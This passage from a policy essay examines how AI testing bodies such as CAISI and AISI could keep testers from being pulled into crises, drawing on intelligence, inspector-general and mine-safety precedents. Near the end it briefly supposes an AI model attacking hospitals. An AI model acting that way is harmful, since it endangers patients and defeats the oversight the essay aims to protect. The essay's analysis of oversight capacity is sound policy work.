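American measures set no such minimum. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that an executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. Because 30 days is a maximum, an agency could test for two days and still comply.

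The Great American AI Act, a draft by two members of the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to have a licensed outside auditor, but they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would license and oversee the auditors, which would add to its work. Transformer reported that, by July 2026, the sponsors had not introduced the draft as a bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately. The draft had lost the support of most Democrats because of a clause overriding state AI laws.

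### Ring-fenced staff

Ring-fencing protects staff time rather than a set amount of finished work. A US commission recommended it for intelligence analysts in 2005, after investigating why the spy agencies had been wrong about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The commission found that daily requests from policymakers left analysts little time for research. One Iraq analyst had stopped reading incoming intelligence reports and relied on a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons to pick out the important ones.

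*Analysis*, a chapter of the WMD Commission's report, proposed a long-term research unit that would "wall off" analysts from this pressure. To keep the unit in touch with current events and its research useful, at least half of the analysts would rotate in from other agencies, typically for two years, and then take what they had learned back to their old offices.

The government created the unit within about a year, first calling it the Long Range Analysis Unit. In a July 2006 progress report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the spy agencies, described it as a haven for long-term projects. The unit was part of the National Intelligence Council, the body responsible for long-range analysis, and had already completed an assessment of efforts to promote democracy abroad. It later became the Strategic Futures Group, according to Georgetown University's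 *Casimir Yost*, a profile of one of its directors. The Ditchley Foundation's *Mr Casimir Yost* dates the change to 2011. The group's main product was a report on global trends every four years.

The rest of the council had less protection. Treverton and Hutchings, two of its former chairs, wrote that it produced about 700 papers in 2016. More than half were memos to senior officials at the National Security Council, who met almost daily and kept asking for more. Treverton and Hutchings argue that these requests displaced strategic analysis, though they admit to some nostalgia. Their account shows that the pressure continued, but they do not say how many of the memos came from the Strategic Futures Group, so it is unclear from their account whether the wall protected that group.

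In August 2025 the government abolished the group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accused it of pushing a partisan agenda and said a draft of the next global trends report had broken professional standards. But according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told the New York Times that some of the report's contents, especially on climate change, had become an obstacle to the administration's agenda.

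On either account, the unit was not closed to free its analysts for an emergency. It had lasted 19 years under two names. Putting analysts in a separate unit makes it harder to borrow them one at a time, but it also gives opponents a single unit to abolish.

A firmer legal basis would give CAISI some protection against abolition. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. The House science committee amended the bill in late June 2026. Some members had wanted closer to the $100 million in the Great American AI Act, but the budget rules blocked their amendments. The bill had not become law when Transformer reported on it in July. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

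Even if the bill passes, a legal role and a larger budget would not by themselves stop officials from lending out CAISI's testers. The FBI, for example, used fewer agents on health care fraud than its separate funding for that work covered. To keep testers on testing, the law would also have to limit what other work they could do.

British plans offer AISI less. In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, also announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the speech mentions no legal basis for AISI, no right to test models and no protected budget.

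Among companies, OpenAI came closest to reserving resources for oversight when it promised 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team. The promise failed partly because nobody had defined how to calculate the share. OpenAI's commitment to pause development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability would relieve pressure to meet a launch date. But the pause depends on testers discovering that a model has reached that level, so the commitment is weakest when they are short of time.

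### Separate overseers for the emergency

MSHA took people off inspections to staff its accident teams because it had no other experts to send. Congress has sometimes avoided this problem by creating temporary overseers with their own staff and money, as it did for reconstruction in Iraq and Afghanistan and for pandemic spending.

The inspector general for Iraq reported 90 convictions and nearly $2 billion in financial benefits, of which almost $645 million was direct savings, according to POGO's *SIGIR Releases Its Final Report*. In its final report, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, SIGAR (2026), counted more than $4.6 billion in savings, about 3% of the $148.2 billion Congress had provided to rebuild the country. It also identified at least $26 billion of waste, fraud and abuse, most of which had presumably already been lost when it was found. Its investigations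 led to 171 convictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’*.

Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) in March 2020, in the same law that provided $2.2 trillion of emergency spending. Dieffenbach (2026), testifying for the committee, said it cost about $18.5 million a year and had helped recover over $500 million. At that rate it would have cost about $111 million over six years, less than a quarter of the amount recovered. This comparison overstates what the committee achieved alone, because other investigators and prosecutors also worked on those cases. PRAC (2026) says its support has contributed to more than 1,200 investigations, involving potential losses of $2.5 billion.

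The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) seems to have taken few people from other watchdogs, at least recently. PRAC's *Report to Congress* (2026) lists an executive director, 25 employees, 41 contractors and one person on loan. The 19 inspectors general who sit on the committee still run their own offices.

A temporary overseer's main drawback is that it starts work after the emergency has begun. Congress set up SIGAR in 2008, seven years into the war in Afghanistan. PRAC started at the same time as the spending it was meant to watch, but it had no system ready for checking applicants' data. Global Government Forum's *US pandemic accountability committee gets funding to continue work to 2034* (2025) reports the committee's later estimate that such checks could have saved almost $80 billion. That is about 160 times the amount the committee has helped to recover.

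Officials may also ignore or obstruct a temporary body. SIGAR's acting head, Gene Aloise, told reporters that during the war his office had been "just a little blip in this whole room of noise". He said the Biden administration refused to cooperate for about a year after the 2021 withdrawal, arguing that SIGAR's authority had ended when the troops left. CBS News reports that cooperation resumed only under pressure from Congress.

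A permanent body could avoid the late start. The House bill *To establish fraud prevention and program integrity functions* (2026), introduced in April, would create a permanent inspector general for fraud across the whole government. Years earlier, the inspector general for Iraq had recommended a permanent office for overseas operations.

None of the bodies that handled the AI incidents of summer 2026 was a dedicated investigator with its own staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all turned to METR, which also tests new models. The British amendments would ensure that someone can review a serious incident, but the announcement did not specify who. If the work fell to AISI, the new law would itself divert staff from testing. A separate team of investigators would avoid this.

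### Reserves, return dates and registers

Even a small reserve can greatly shorten delays in an office nearly at full capacity. A surge roster, a list of qualified people who have agreed to help when called, is cheaper than employing spare staff. The WMD Commission wanted intelligence managers to bring in outside experts this way during a crisis. It also wanted them to know each analyst's skills beforehand, so they would not have to search for people once the crisis had begun. By July 2006 ODNI had a catalogue of 17,000 analysts that recorded their languages, experience and current jobs.

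A roster is only useful if the people on it can start at once. When MSHA was short of inspectors in 2007, it had 257 trainees, but none could inspect a coal mine alone until they had finished their training and received formal authorisation. People on a roster also have other jobs, so calling up a tester from another evaluator may leave that evaluator short of testers.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's standards for testing frontier models. The centres could also serve as a reserve for AI testing, although that is not the proposal's stated purpose. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Pentagon, which might want the same experts in a national security emergency.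 This was still only a proposal in October 2026.

A return date set at the start limits how long staff are on loan. To complete its inspections in 2007, MSHA sent inspectors to understaffed districts for two weeks at a time. The lending districts knew when to expect them back, whereas the FBI's fraud squads had no such date. However, whoever sets a date can extend it. Congress kept oversight going by moving PRAC's closing date to 2034 and giving it another $88 million, but a manager can extend a loan of testers just as easily.

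Crisis assignments would be extended less often if extending them took some effort. For example, a rule could return staff automatically unless a senior official signs a statement explaining why the crisis still needs them and which checks are not being done while they are away. Anthropic's conditions for returning engineers to product work in 2026 were similar, but they did nothing to bring testers back.

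Managers can use a register of suspended work to see what returning staff need to do. In July 2020, the Department of Labor's inspector general recommended that MSHA keep one to track the backlog from its suspended and reduced activities, and that it plan how to clear that backlog. MSHA agreed, but replied that it had no backlog of inspections required by law, according to Safety+Health's *COVID-19 pandemic*. The inspector general's office has since closed the recommendation.

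The 2023 audit makes that reply look less reassuring, because if an agency can cancel a required inspection by visiting an idle mine, the inspection never enters the backlog. A register therefore needs a list of planned work that the agency cannot shorten without disclosing it, and someone outside the agency should check that list.

An AI register should also record a missed pre-release test as lost rather than overdue, because such a test loses much of its value at launch. It should list the number of days planned, the number the testers actually had, and the reason for the difference. Entries like these for the summer of 2026 would have shown how much testing AISI stopped and how much it only postponed.

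### The cost of holding experts back

One objection to all these protections is that they keep scarce experts on their usual work when an emergency makes them most needed elsewhere. The best example is Nigeria, where a rule confining polio staff to polio work in July 2014 would have left the country without its most experienced emergency managers when it faced Ebola in Lagos. Polio surveillance turned out not to need that protection. An AI institute could face a similar choice if a model were attacking hospitals and the few people who understood it were busy testing the next model.

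The objection defeats a complete ban on lending staff, but it is much weaker against a limit. In an office with 10 testers, for example, the first tester lent to the crisis might avert 100 units of harm (the units are arbitrary), the second 90, and so on down to 10, because the most useful jobs are filled first. Routine testing might avert 10 fewer units when the first tester leaves, a further 20 fewer when the second leaves, and so on up to 100 for the last, because the office drops its least valuable tests first.

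| Testers lent | Harm averted in the crisis | Loss to routine testing | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 190 | 30 | 160 |
| 5 | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| 8 | 520 | 360 | 160 |
| 10 | 550 | 550 | 0 |

Lending everyone is no better here than lending no one. A limit of four is slightly too strict, but it would still achieve 240 of the possible 250 units.

In an emergency twice as serious, lending seven people would be best, with a net benefit of 700. Keeping to the limit of four would achieve only 580, so the objection has some force, but sending all 10 would achieve even less, at 550. These figures are invented, and in a serious enough emergency everyone should go. Managers also have to decide before they know how serious the emergency is.

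It therefore makes sense to allow exceptions but make them hard to get. The Navy's mitigation plans were meant to be exceptions, but they became routine. Approval should come from someone who does not need the borrowed staff, and it should expire. The limit should also apply to each specialism separately, because testers are not interchangeable.
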